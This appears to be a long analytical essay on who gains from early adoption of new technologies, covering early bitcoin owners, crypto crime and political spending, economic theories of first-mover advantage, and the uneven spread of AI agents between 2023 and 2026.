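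The 1,000 largest individual investors owned just under 3 million bitcoin, and the largest 10,000 owned about 5 million, roughly a quarter of those in circulation. If bitcoin had 71 million owners, as one exchange estimated, those 10,000 were about 0.014 per cent of them. Makarov and Schoar point out that American wealth is less concentrated, since the richest 0.1 per cent of households own about 16 per cent of it. The comparison is a little unfair, because ownership of a single asset, such as one company's shares, is usually more concentrated than wealth as a whole.

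The true concentration could be higher, since one person may control several of the largest holdings, and Makarov and Schoar treat Nakamoto's coins as if they belonged to about 20,000 different people. It could also be lower, since the keys to some large holdings may be lost. Of the 2.8 million coins in the top 1,000 holdings, about 0.8 million had not moved since 2017. Makarov and Schoar think few of these are lost, because the owners had every reason to look after keys worth a million dollars. But an owner could have lost a key in 2011, when the coins were cheap. Without those 0.8 million coins, the top 1,000 holdings would still have totaled 2 million.

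Mining had become an industry by then. Most miners belong to pools, which combine their computing power and share the rewards. Makarov and Schoar followed the payments from the large pools to their members and found that about 50 miners controlled nearly half of mining capacity. Small miners joined when the price rose and left when it fell, while large ones stayed.

Later figures are hard to compare with earlier ones because new kinds of owner have appeared. By the end of 2025, American exchange-traded funds held more than a million bitcoins for their investors. Strategy, a software company that began buying bitcoin only in 2020, held more than 670,000. A late buyer with enough capital could own more coins than any early miner except Nakamoto.

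### People who arrived late

Bitcoin pays no interest or dividends, so an owner who wants dollars for it has to find a buyer. Much of the early owners' profit came from people who bought later.

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, collected data on more than 200 crypto exchange apps in 95 countries from 2015 to 2022 (Auer, Cornelli and colleagues, 2022, *Crypto trading and Bitcoin prices*). On average, the number of users rose about two months after Bitcoin's price did. Nearly 40 per cent of users were men under 35, and they reacted more strongly to price changes than women and older men did.

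The data do not show what users bought, so Auer and colleagues ran simple simulations. About 73 per cent of users had downloaded their app when bitcoin cost more than $20,000, roughly its price in October 2022, so they would have lost money if they had bought bitcoin on the day of the download and kept it. If every user had instead bought $100 worth each month from the download on, 81 per cent would have lost money, and the median user would have lost $431 of the $900 invested.

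These results depend heavily on the date. Bitcoin had never cost more than $69,000 before the study, so all of these imaginary users would have been in profit in December 2024 if they had held on. But some real users sold during the slump, bought other coins that never recovered, or used an exchange that failed.

Auer and colleagues also found that the largest owners sold while prices rose and small investors bought. Terra and Luna, two linked cryptocurrencies, collapsed in May 2022, and the exchange FTX went bankrupt that November. *Crypto shocks and retail losses* (2023), a follow-up from the same bank, reports that large investors also sold, and small ones bought, as prices fell after both events. Early owners may therefore have benefited from better timing as well as cheaper coins.

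### How to lose an early fortune

James Howells, a Welsh computer engineer, mined about 8,000 bitcoins in 2009. The hard drive holding the key to them went to the rubbish tip in 2013, and Howells spent years asking the local council for permission to dig for it. A judge rejected his claim in January 2025. In 2021, the *New York Times* reported an estimate that about a fifth of all bitcoin was in lost or otherwise inaccessible wallets.

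Other early users trusted an exchange to hold their coins. Mt. Gox, in Tokyo, handled most of the world's bitcoin trading in 2013. It went bankrupt in February 2014 with about 850,000 coins missing, although it later found 200,000 of them. Customers waited ten years before they began to get coins back. By then a sixth of a bitcoin was worth around $10,000, while a whole one had been worth less than $700 at the time of the collapse. Many customers ended up with far more dollars than they had lost, partly because they had been unable to sell.

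FTX customers, by contrast, missed the later rise in bitcoin's price. The exchange's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had used their deposits to support his own trading firm, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in 2024. The bankruptcy plan repaid most customers in dollars, based on what their accounts were worth in November 2022, when bitcoin traded at about $17,000.

Some early adopters lost their coins to the police. Blackburn and colleagues link one early miner, with about 5,400 coins, to Ross Ulbricht, who opened the online drug market Silk Road in 2011. Ulbricht received a life sentence in 2015, and President Trump pardoned him in 2025. The American government seized more than 170,000 bitcoins in the case. It also sold too early, auctioning most of them for a few hundred dollars each.

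### Drugs, ransoms and inflation

Bitcoin let Silk Road's customers pay strangers for illegal goods without meeting them or using a bank that might block the payment. These early adopters gained because they could do something new, regardless of what happened to bitcoin's price.

Estimates of how much bitcoin people used for crime vary widely. Blackburn and colleagues cite a study by Sean Foley and two co-authors that linked 46 per cent of transactions to illegal activity. Makarov and Schoar find that illegal transactions, scams and gambling together made up less than 3 per cent of volume. The figures differ partly because the first is a share of the number of transactions and the second is a share of their value. A small drug purchase counts as one transaction, just like a million-dollar transfer between exchanges, but adds almost nothing to volume. The Foley study also covers earlier years,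 when there was less speculation, and Makarov and Schoar can count only the criminals they identify.

Criminals' advantage over the police has shrunk in one respect, because the blockchain is permanent and investigators can apply new tracing methods to ten-year-old payments. Criminals respond by sending money through chains of temporary addresses and mixing it with legitimate funds. Makarov and Schoar found this pattern around Hydra, a large Russian-language drug market. The American exchange Coinbase had received only 126 bitcoins directly from Hydra but 218,000 from addresses close to it, though much of that money may have been clean. Specialised networks now sell laundering as a service, so criminals no longer need to do it themselves, according to Chainalysis' *2026 Crypto Crime Report Introduction* (2026).

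Ransomware groups, which lock a victim's files and demand money to unlock them, gained even more. A ransom of millions of dollars would be slow to collect through a bank and easy to trace. In May 2021 the owner of the Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel for the American east coast, paid 75 bitcoins, then worth about $4.4 million, within a day of an attack. The FBI recovered most of the coins a month later.

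Cryptocurrency has also helped people whose governments mismanage money or restrict its movement. Because Bitcoin's price is volatile, many of them save in stablecoins instead, which are tokens that a company promises to exchange for a fixed amount of money, usually one dollar. In Argentina, where prices tripled in 2023, people who had changed their pesos into stablecoins kept most of the value of their savings. Paper dollars would have done the same, but they are harder to buy in large amounts or send abroad.

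It is unclear how common this is. Auer and colleagues found high use of exchange apps in Turkey, which had severe inflation, but also in Singapore, the United States and Britain. Across all countries, the price of bitcoin explained the number of new users much better than distrust of local institutions did.

### North Korea's thefts

North Korea has probably gained more from cryptocurrency as a tool than anyone else. Sanctions cut it off from most of the world's banks, so money that moves without banks is worth more to it than to an ordinary thief. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* counts 100 thefts since 2017, with $7.4 billion of the total taken in 2026. Five large thefts account for $9.1 billion.

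One of the five thefts was from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. The hackers broke into a computer at the company that made Bybit's wallet software and changed what Bybit's staff saw on their screens. The staff then approved what looked like a routine transfer, which sent about $1.5 billion to the hackers.

On 29 October 2026 hackers took about four times as much from Binance, the largest exchange. Two days later the FBI blamed North Korea, according to Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. Most of the money left Binance in about 20 minutes. The thieves then had to get rid of their stablecoins quickly, because the companies that issue these coins can freeze them. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) describes how they swapped $325 million of stablecoins for only $285 million of ether, another cryptocurrency, losing about an eighth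 of the value to avoid a freeze.

The first freezes came less than an hour after the theft began. They eventually covered nearly $2.7 billion, but TRM Labs says the thieves still held $2.4 billion in assets that have no issuer. Stablecoin issuers can freeze their coins, and bitcoin and ether were useful to North Korea because they have no issuer who can do that. Binance promised to cover its users' losses from its own assets, according to *Binance says 90% of losses from $6.3bn hack covered* (The Irish Times, 2026).

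North Korea's advantage in stealing cryptocurrency lies in complements that few rivals have, including state-trained hackers and a government that will not arrest them. Being early explains little of its success, since its main thefts came long after bitcoin's launch and anyone can download the same software. Lee (2026) notes in the South Korean outlet iNews24 that a United Nations panel once estimated that stolen cryptocurrency supplied half of the country's foreign-currency income. Radcliffe reports that American agencies see the stolen cryptocurrency as a major source of money for weapons.

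### Campaign money and the 2025 law

Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main political group in the United States, is a super PAC, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Most of its early money came from Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. These donors are infrastructure owners and an investor in them, not people who mined coins in 2009. Exchanges earn fees whether their customers win or lose. Makarov and Schoar link 75 per cent of real bitcoin volume since 2015 to exchanges and similar businesses.

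In 2024 Fairshake and its affiliates spent about $40 million against Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio who had criticised the crypto industry. Brown lost, and Fairshake said he was leaving the Senate "thanks to our efforts" (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). The money may have mattered, since Brown lost by less than four points. But Trump won Ohio by eleven, so Brown ran well ahead of his party and might have lost even without the spending.

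In July 2025 the industry got the GENIUS Act, the first major federal law on stablecoins. It requires issuers to hold a dollar of safe assets for every dollar of tokens and to publish what they hold. Eighteen Democratic senators voted for it. According to White, much of the industry's leverage comes from lawmakers' fear of its money, which could affect votes in Congress without changing an election. This is plausible but hard to test. The law also had support from people who wanted safer stablecoins and from the Treasury, which expected issuers to buy government debt as reserves.

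Some of the industry's gains came from the president instead. In February 2025, a month after Trump took office, the Securities and Exchange Commission dropped its lawsuit against Coinbase. Fairshake had stayed out of the presidential race, although some of its backers had donated to Trump separately.

### The Trump family

Trump called bitcoin a scam in 2021. In September 2024 he and his sons launched a cryptocurrency business, World Liberty Financial. Three days before his inauguration, he began promoting a coin called $TRUMP, which has no use beyond trading. Reuters calculated that the family made about $800 million from cryptocurrency in the first half of 2025, far more than from its other businesses.

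Buying the $TRUMP coin hours before others could be worth millions of dollars. CNBC reported in May 2025 that 58 wallets had made more than $10 million each, while about 764,000 had lost money. Trump's companies and their partners collected fees on both groups' trades.

World Liberty issues its own stablecoin, so Trump signed a law regulating a product his family sells. In 2025 an investment firm backed by Abu Dhabi used that stablecoin to put $2 billion into Binance. That October Trump pardoned Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, who had pleaded guilty to failing to maintain proper controls against money laundering. The White House denies any conflict of interest, and the order of events does not prove a deal. Still, the family came to cryptocurrency 15 years late and could earn more from it than almost any early user, because it had fame and political power to sell alongside the coins.

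### Testing the money in 2026

The 2026 midterm elections were a better test of what campaign money could do, because Brown ran for the Senate in the same state again. Cryptocurrency groups spent more than $40 million supporting his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, and another $24 million opposing Brown, according to Grigera Naón (2026), in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*. This time Brown won, in a year that favoured Democrats, even though the industry had spent much more against him than in 2024.

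Fairshake nevertheless said that its candidates had won 86 of 93 races, or 92 per cent. White separates the races by how close they were:

| Type of race | Candidates Fairshake backed | Winners |
|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was the clear or likely favourite | 74 | 74 |
| Competitive | 18 | 10 |

Most of the wins are therefore weak evidence of Fairshake's power. White argues that it spreads small sums among likely winners to reward friends and raise its success rate, and that it achieved its claimed 91 per cent success rate in 2024 the same way. About half of the $154.5 million it spent in 2026 supported candidates who lost.

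The results in competitive races look like chance, but the money may still have had an effect. Grigera Naón notes that much of it went to candidates who were behind, and some of them may have lost by less because of it. Fairshake's network also spent about $75 million supporting Republicans and $30 million supporting Democrats, which probably made its record look better in 2024 and worse in 2026. It did better in competitive primaries, where voters cannot choose by party. White calculates that the industry's groups spent $48.5 million in such primaries, $30.8 million of it backing winners.

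The industry had suffered its main defeat in Congress before the election. In September 2026 the Senate, still under Republican control, blocked the Clarity Act, which would have set wider rules for cryptocurrency. The industry's money had not been enough to get the bill through, even while its reputation from 2024 was intact. Its groups had raised roughly $260 million, however, and still had almost $90 million left after the midterms.

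## Why some early leads lasted: explanations offered by 2024

The first bitcoin miners who kept their coins are still rich, while Getco soon lost most of its profit and Gutenberg probably lost his workshop. Economists and political scientists have offered four main explanations for differences like these, drawing on farming, business strategy, war and economic growth.

### Cochrane's treadmill

In 1958 the American agricultural economist Willard Cochrane tried to explain why farmers kept adopting better methods without getting richer. The first farmers to use a new method earn more, because their costs fall while the price of their crop stays the same. As their neighbours copy them, output grows and the price drops, so the remaining farmers have to adopt the method just to keep up.

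Godden (1986), in *Agricultural Product Prices and Farm Technological Change*, lists the conditions under which the argument holds: new methods keep arriving, each farm is too small to affect the price, people buy little extra food when it gets cheaper, and supply grows faster than demand.

Suppose every farm sells 100 sacks of grain at $10 each and has costs of $800. A new method produces 110 sacks for the same cost. Once all the farms use it, the extra grain pushes the price down to $8.

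| | Price per sack | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any farm before the new method | $10 | $1,000 | $200 |
| The first farm to adopt | $10 | $1,100 | $300 |
| Any farm after all have adopted | $8 | $880 | $80 |
| A farm that refuses when the rest adopt | $8 | $800 | $0 |

Every farm ends up with less profit than before, but none can afford to go back to the old method. Customers get cheaper grain. Profits can recover if some farms close and the price rises again. Teigen's *Agricultural Policy, Technology Adoption, and Farm Structure* describes a US Department of Agriculture model that ends with fewer farms, more output and about the same profit per farm as under the old technology.

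Godden objects to Cochrane's claim that falling prices push farmers to adopt. In the example, the ten extra sacks are worth $100 at the old price and only $80 at the new one, so a lower price gives farmers less reason to switch. British farmers did modernise between 1950 and 1970 while prices fell, but Godden points out that machinery was also getting cheaper relative to labour and land. The objection is a good one against Cochrane's account of why farmers adopt, but it is weaker against his account of who keeps the profit, since early adopters lose their windfall either way.

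Farmers who adopt new seeds early may gain a permanent advantage. Godden suggests that successful early adopters could absorb the farms of neighbours who fell behind, and would then own more land long after everyone had the same seeds.

Low American farm incomes are consistent with the treadmill, but they are weak evidence for it because trade and the weather also affect them. Blank (2018), in *The Profit Problem of American Agriculture*, notes that forecasters expected that year's inflation-adjusted farm income to be the lowest in nearly two decades, despite more than 80 years of government help.

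The treadmill is also harder on farmers who cannot get a loan or training. Black farmers fell from 14 per cent of American farm operators in 1920 to 4 per cent in 1969. *King and Cochrane* (Hutchins and De Marinis, 2025) links this decline to discrimination in policies on land, education and financial assistance. If that is correct, many Black farmers fell behind because they lacked the support that white farmers could get.

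Cochrane's argument works well for high-frequency trading firms, which all had to buy faster equipment because their rivals did, but not for bitcoin, whose early owners got richer as more people adopted it.

### Lieberman and Montgomery on first movers

In *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), the business scholars Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery describe three ways the first firm in a market can keep its advantage. It can stay ahead technically, through patents or experience. It can buy up scarce resources, such as the best sites, before rivals arrive. Or its customers may find it expensive to switch. Ten years later, Lieberman and Montgomery added network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it.

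Latecomers have advantages too. They can copy the pioneer's work, wait to see what customers want, or enter with a newer technology while the pioneer is stuck with old equipment and habits. In their later handbook chapter *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study in which imitators duplicated patented inventions for about 65 per cent of the original cost and copied 60 per cent of the inventions within four years.

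The evidence that early leads last is better for market share than for profit. In money market funds, which are easy to copy, first movers had an average share of 29.2 per cent, second movers 19.2 per cent and third movers 5.7 per cent. But a study of profits across many industries found that pioneers earned more than followers for only the first 12 to 14 years. After that, followers tended to earn more, apparently because pioneers had higher costs.

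Rivals also respond faster than they used to. Among 46 major new products, the average wait before a competitor entered fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. Samsung therefore had to win its lead in memory chips again with each generation, and it did so by using the high profits early in one generation to pay for the next.

A study of 45 office products and consumer durables found that pioneers generally survived for less time where network effects were stronger, but for more radical and more technically advanced products, stronger network effects went with longer survival. Compatibility also matters. The American broadcaster CBS introduced a colour television system that could not receive existing black-and-white programmes, and it lost to a later RCA system that could.

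Lieberman has become "arguably the field's loudest skeptic", according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*. He and Montgomery think people should be suspicious of any claimed first-mover advantage that isn't backed by an explanation of how it works. Their evidence is about firms that sell new products, so it applies only partly to firms that use them. A firm that uses a new product can also take the best sites or make it hard for customers to switch, but it rarely owns the patent on the product.

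### Horowitz on armies and navies

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that whether a country benefits from a new way of fighting depends on how much money the innovation requires and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Nuclear weapons are expensive but need fairly little reorganisation, so they widened the gap between the great powers and everyone else. Aircraft carriers need a lot of money and a lot of reorganisation. Most countries looked for ways to sink them instead of copying them, according to a review of the book in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*.

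Being first can even help a rival. The dreadnought, a powerful new kind of battleship that Britain launched in 1906, made older battleships obsolete. Britain had the most old battleships to replace, which let Germany narrow the gap.

Britain also invented the aircraft carrier, in 1918. Its navy was the best in the world at using battleships, and at first it wanted carriers mainly so that aircraft could spot targets for the battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and learned to use carriers as floating airfields, as Horowitz (2018) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. Similarly, every country in Europe had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph by the mid-nineteenth century, but Prussia was the first to work out how to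 combine them to move and direct an army.

Horowitz still thinks being first can be an advantage. If an innovation spreads slowly, the first country to use it keeps its edge, and expensive technologies with no civilian use tend to spread slowly. The think tank CNAS (2018) gives the example of American stealth aircraft and satellite-guided weapons, which other countries took decades to match.

The theory did less well in a statistical test. Horowitz looked at 233 terrorist groups and found that older ones, which he expected to be more set in their ways, were less likely to take up suicide bombing. Gilli and Gilli (2015), in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, object that he counted a group's age from its founding to 2006 even if it had disbanded long before. Of the 41 groups that adopted the tactic, 18 were founded after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so they may have adopted it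 because it was already famous. When Gilli and Gilli controlled for how heavily armoured each group's enemy was, the link with organisation lost statistical significance in seven of nine versions of the test. They accept that organisation matters for other innovations, such as drones. The best support for Horowitz therefore comes from a small number of persuasive histories, such as that of the aircraft carrier.

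### Ding on whole economies

*Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, argues that broad adoption of general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, matters more to a country's rise (as Wellisz explains in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, 2024) than dominating a few new industries and collecting the profits. Such adoption takes decades and depends on having enough ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to each industry.

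In one of Ding's examples, from the late nineteenth century, Germany led the new chemical industry, but the United States became the largest industrial power. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and standard parts through American factories. In another, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s but never overtook the United States, where computers spread more widely through the economy.

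These are only a few cases, and countries also rise and fall for other reasons. The political scientist Daniel Drezner calls Ding's book "an apolitical theory of great-power transitions" in a 2025 *Asia Policy* roundtable. Politics mattered in the case of the printing press, since the Thirty Years' War held back the German cities that had it first.

Horowitz argues that a country leading in a technology gains little if its armed forces cannot reorganise around the technology, and Ding argues that the country gains little if only a few companies use it. Both disagree with the view that the inventor's lead decides who gains, which Vladimir Putin expressed in 2017 when he said that the leader in AI "will become the ruler of the world".

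Horowitz and Ding agree less about diffusion. Horowitz mostly treats it as a threat to whoever is ahead, because rivals catch up, while Ding argues that a country gets ahead when a technology spreads through its own economy. Both can be true if a technology spreads faster at home than abroad. But then the interests of a country and its leading firms diverge, because when the technology reaches a firm's local competitors, the country gets richer and the firm loses its lead.

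### The four cases compared

| | Printing press | Telegraph | Algorithmic trading | Cryptocurrency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lead time** | About 10 years for Gutenberg's circle, decades for some cities | 2 years for the Blancs, over 40 for Western Union | Microseconds in a race, a few years for some firms | About 4 years of easy mining |
| **Who gained most** | Well-funded printers, merchants, Protestant princes | Network owners, large firms with many branches | A few fast trading firms, exchanges | Early owners who held on, exchanges, North Korea |
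| **Who lost** | Gutenberg, scribes, the Catholic Church | Bordeaux bond traders, newspapers outside the Associated Press, Germany in 1914 | Slower traders and their customers | Many late buyers, customers of failed or hacked exchanges |
| **Was there a chokepoint?** | Only briefly, while few people could make type | Yes: wires and submarine cables | Yes: the exchanges | Partly: exchanges and stablecoin issuers |
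| **Were gains shared or taken?** | Mostly shared through cheaper books, but princes took Church property | Shared in cotton, taken in bond trading | Shared through cheaper trading, taken in sniping | Mostly taken from later buyers and theft victims |
| **What ended the lead** | Trained printers moved to other cities | Exposure for the Blancs, the telephone for Western Union, radio for British cables | Faster rivals, though a few firms still win most races | Smaller rewards and specialised machines, though early owners kept their wealth |

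Those who controlled something others needed, such as Western Union's wires or Britain's cables, kept their leads longest. But owners could keep prices high only while there was no competing route, as the Atlantic cable companies and Spread Networks found.

A user could stay ahead even without a network if it had scarce resources that complemented the technology. Swift had its branches, the Venetian printing syndicates had capital, and North Korea has trained hackers. In each case, rivals could get the technology itself fairly easily.

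It is more doubtful that leads last longer in contests decided by small margins. Getco's decline suggests that a leader in high-frequency trading can lose its place quickly, because a slightly faster rival takes nearly everything. Such contests make a lead valuable while it lasts, but they probably prolong it only when the leader can spend its profits on staying ahead, as Samsung did.

Rules often protected established firms more than the earliest ones. London's printers got their near-monopoly a century after Gutenberg, and the Associated Press was about twenty years old when it signed its contract with Western Union. Johannes of Speyer's monopoly in Venice came early but did not outlive him. Money, organisation and friends in office seem to help firms shape the rules more than early use of the technology does.

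### Problems with using these cases

The cases all involve technologies that changed the world, which makes early adoption look better than it is. A fair sample would also include many technologies that failed, such as CBS's colour television system, and most of their early adopters would have gained nothing.

The same problem affects histories of firms. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study of 36 product categories in which 47 per cent of market pioneers failed, compared with 8 per cent of the firms that became early market leaders. Records often go back only to the first firm that succeeded, so a historian who relied on them would mistake that firm for the pioneer and conclude that going first is fairly safe. Surviving records of early printers or bitcoin miners could mislead in the same way, since people who lost everything left fewer traces.

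It can also be hard to decide who was early. The study counts Xerox as a latecomer to copying machines, but Lieberman and Montgomery consider it the pioneer of plain-paper copiers. Moving Xerox from one group to the other changes the comparison. Strategy, which began buying bitcoin in 2020, may look like a late adopter now but an early one in 2050.

Many of the winners were rich or skilled before they adopted the new technology. Fust and the newspapers that founded the Associated Press, for example, already had money. A capable firm is more likely to move early and to do well afterwards, so its success may have little to do with timing. Comparisons of early and late adopters that ignore this will usually exaggerate the value of being early.

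Four cases are also too few to separate the effects of four causes. If each cause is either present or absent, there are 16 possible combinations, and the table covers at most four. And the causes tend to occur together. Western Union had a network, plenty of capital and friends in Congress, so it is hard to tell which mattered most.

Comparisons within a case are more useful. Swift and the local butcher could send the same telegrams, but only Swift had branches to connect. Germany and Britain both owned Atlantic cables in 1914, but Germany's ran through the English Channel. These comparisons make it more likely that complements and chokepoints prolong a lead, though they cannot show how often.

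### Five predictions about AI agents

Horowitz wrote in 2018 that leads in AI could be short, because commercial software usually spreads fast. But they could last longer if only the richest companies and countries could afford the computing power, or if the most important military uses came from military research. Ding's argument about countries would take decades to test, so the predictions below are about the people, firms and governments that use agents or supply them.

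1. **Early access alone will not keep a user ahead for long.** Most of the extra profit should disappear within about a year of rivals getting an equivalent agent. If firms with no other advantage are still clearly ahead after that, the treadmill is a poor guide to AI.

2. **Users with better complements will gain more from the same agent.** Firms that have useful data and skilled staff, and that reorganise their work, should stay ahead even after everyone can buy the agent. It would count against this if beginners and small new firms gained just as much.

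3. **Owners of chokepoints will keep high profits for longer than most users.** This should apply to makers of advanced chips and large cloud companies. Model developers are in a weaker position if customers can easily switch between them, and their prices should fall as telegram prices did. Steady or rising prices for the same level of capability would be evidence against that, and so would a collapse in profits from chips and cloud computing.

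4. **Early access will be worth most where a small edge decides the winner.** Trading, computer security and bidding for contracts are likely examples, and much of the gain there should come from rivals. The prediction fails if early users gain just as much in ordinary production, or if their rivals in these contests lose little.

5. **Lasting political gains will go mainly to people who already had money, office or organisation.** A movement or small state that rose mainly by using agents early, and kept its new power for years after its opponents had them too, would be a strong counterexample.

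## Who got capable AI agents first, 2023 to 2026

In early 2023, people who used AI usually typed a question into a chatbot, read the answer and did the rest of the work themselves. An agent does more of the work by planning a step, carrying it out with a tool such as a web browser, checking the result and deciding what to do next. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude models could work this way for hours, according to the June edition of the company's Economic Index, a regular study of how customers use Claude (Anthropic, 2026).

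Blog posts illustrate the change. When people write one in Claude's chat app or in Cowork, its product for office tasks, the median conversation has 13 exchanges. In Claude Code, an agent mainly for programmers, the median session that produces a blog post contains a single human instruction. Claude Code users get Anthropic's strongest models more often, but when Anthropic compared only sessions on the same mid-range model, Claude still made more of the decisions in Claude Code. The product therefore seems to matter as well as the model.

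Sharp and colleagues argue that delegation makes agents different from tools. A better tool lets someone work faster, but their own time still limits what they can do, whereas someone who delegates can pursue several goals at once. Agents may also deal directly with other people's agents, for example when negotiating a price, and the owner of the better agent may get the better deal. The printing press and the telegraph could not act on someone's behalf in this way. Trading algorithms could buy and sell without anyone approving each trade, but each could do only one kind of job.

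### Three kinds of gap

In Sharp and colleagues' framework, people can differ in whether they have an agent (availability), how good it is (quality) and how many they can run (quantity). Quality includes intelligence, speed, reliability, access to tools and data, and disposition. Disposition matters because an aggressive agent may be good at haggling but bad at customer service.

Differences in the number of agents and their reliability can multiply. Suppose each agent attempts one task a day. A person with one agent that succeeds half the time gets half a finished task a day on average. A firm with 100 agents that succeed nine times in ten gets 90, or 180 times as much, although each of its agents is only 1.8 times as reliable. This assumes the firm has 100 tasks worth doing each day and does not need to check the results. If its staff must check them and can check only ten a day, the firm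 gets about nine usable results a day, or 18 times as much as the person.

### Who uses AI at all

Most figures count any use of AI, including chatbots, so they overstate how many people have agents. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users in total. Google's Gemini app has passed 1 billion monthly users, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) reports that the share of US adults who use generative AI outside work rose from 36 to 50 per cent between August 2024 and November 2025, and the share of workers who use it at work rose from 33 to 41 per cent.

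Estimates of the share of businesses using AI range from a quarter to nearly nine in ten. The lowest comes from the US Census Bureau's survey, as reported in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives. Benaich (2026) compares the Census survey with data from the payments company Ramp and a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in *AI adoption in 2026*.

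| Who is in the sample | Share using AI | What counts as use |
|---|---|---|
| A representative sample of US businesses (Census Bureau, September to October 2026) | 24.6% | Any use in a business function in the past two weeks |
| US businesses that pay through Ramp (September 2026) | 55.9% | Paying for an AI product that month |
| Firms in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia (Yotzov and colleagues) | 69% | The firm actively uses AI |
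| Respondents in 97 countries (McKinsey, May to June 2026) | Nearly 90% | Regular use in at least one business function |

The Census figure is probably the best guide to ordinary American firms, because Ramp's customers are not a random sample and 36 per cent of McKinsey's respondents work at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. Use can also be very light: the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

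The share of businesses that said they used AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023, when the Census Bureau first asked, to about 10 per cent by late 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The Bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, so later figures are not comparable with the earlier ones. Under the new wording, use rose from 17.3 to 24.6 per cent in less than a year.

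Large firms are ahead in using AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averages the six surveys up to early October 2026 and finds that 40.7 per cent of businesses with 250 or more employees used AI. Firms with five to nine employees had the lowest rate, 21.1 per cent, slightly below that of the smallest firms. A year earlier, before the survey question changed, the rates ran from about 7 to 13 per cent. The gap between the highest and lowest rates grew from about 6 percentage points to nearly 20, but the highest was a little under twice the lowest both times. This is roughly what would happen if firms of every size were adopting AI at a similar pace from different starting points.

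Industry matters much more than firm size for AI adoption in Ramp's data, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). Software, publishing and other information businesses have had the highest adoption rates since 2023, with finance close behind, while construction firms, hotels and restaurants have the lowest. Occupations differ even more. Computer and mathematical workers are about 4 per cent of American employees, but their kind of work makes up roughly 30 per cent of Claude use. Only 12 per cent of the Claude users in Anthropic's survey were women, and they did less of their work in Claude Code than men in similar occupations. The survey left out infrequent users, so its results apply more to heavy users than to everyone who has tried Claude.

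The gaps between countries are larger still. In September 2025 Anthropic compared each country's use of Claude with its working-age population. Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as its population would predict and Canada 2.9 times, while India used it 0.27 times as much and Nigeria 0.2. The average working-age person in Singapore used Claude about 23 times as much as their counterpart in Nigeria. Other chatbots may be more evenly spread, but in January 2026 Anthropic still found that income per head explained much of the difference between countries. Use was becoming more even within the United States, and the states could reach equal use per person in two to five years if the trend continued.

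### Better agents for people who pay

Most people use the free versions of AI products. In mid-2026, more than 50 million of ChatGPT's over 900 million weekly users paid for a subscription, about one in eighteen, according to Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots*. People who ran coding agents were "a fraction of that fraction". Axios places two groups above them, preview users, who get a model before its general release, and insiders at the AI companies.

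What people pay affects which model they get and how fast it runs. Anthropic's Opus models, which cost more than Sonnet, are used in 54 per cent of Claude Code sessions but only 10 per cent of those in chat and Cowork. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, sells a version of the model that runs two to three times faster for about twice the price (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). People who pay more can also get a product sooner. OpenAI launched its Dots personal agents for its more expensive subscriptions in September 2026 and opened them to people paying $20 a month on 2 December (Fortune, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026).

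Some buyers cannot get certain models at any price. OpenAI first offered its Sol model only to trusted partners, and Anthropic limits its Mythos models to approved organisations, mainly for security reasons. Governments can also restrict access, as when US export controls took Anthropic's Fable offline for nearly three weeks in June.

### Many agents at once

Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million output tokens. An agent that wrote a million tokens a day would cost $20 a day, plus a charge for the text it read. A hundred such agents would cost $2,000 a day, or $730,000 a year, plus the same charge for each. A freelancer could afford one, and a medium-sized company could afford a hundred if they did useful work.

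Better-paid work already uses more computing. In the June data, a typical work conversation about a task from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as one about a task from the worst-paid third. Pay and token use are only loosely related, though. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about their tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens.

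The time people have to direct agents and check their work may soon replace money as the main limit on using them. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, where 80 per cent of the delays in agent sessions happen because an agent is waiting for a person, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Many now spend time building tools to monitor their agents instead. If other firms run into the same problem, a rich firm that wants to get ahead will need both more agents and people who can judge which results to look at. Rivals may find those people harder to hire than agents are to buy.

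### Developers as the earliest adopters

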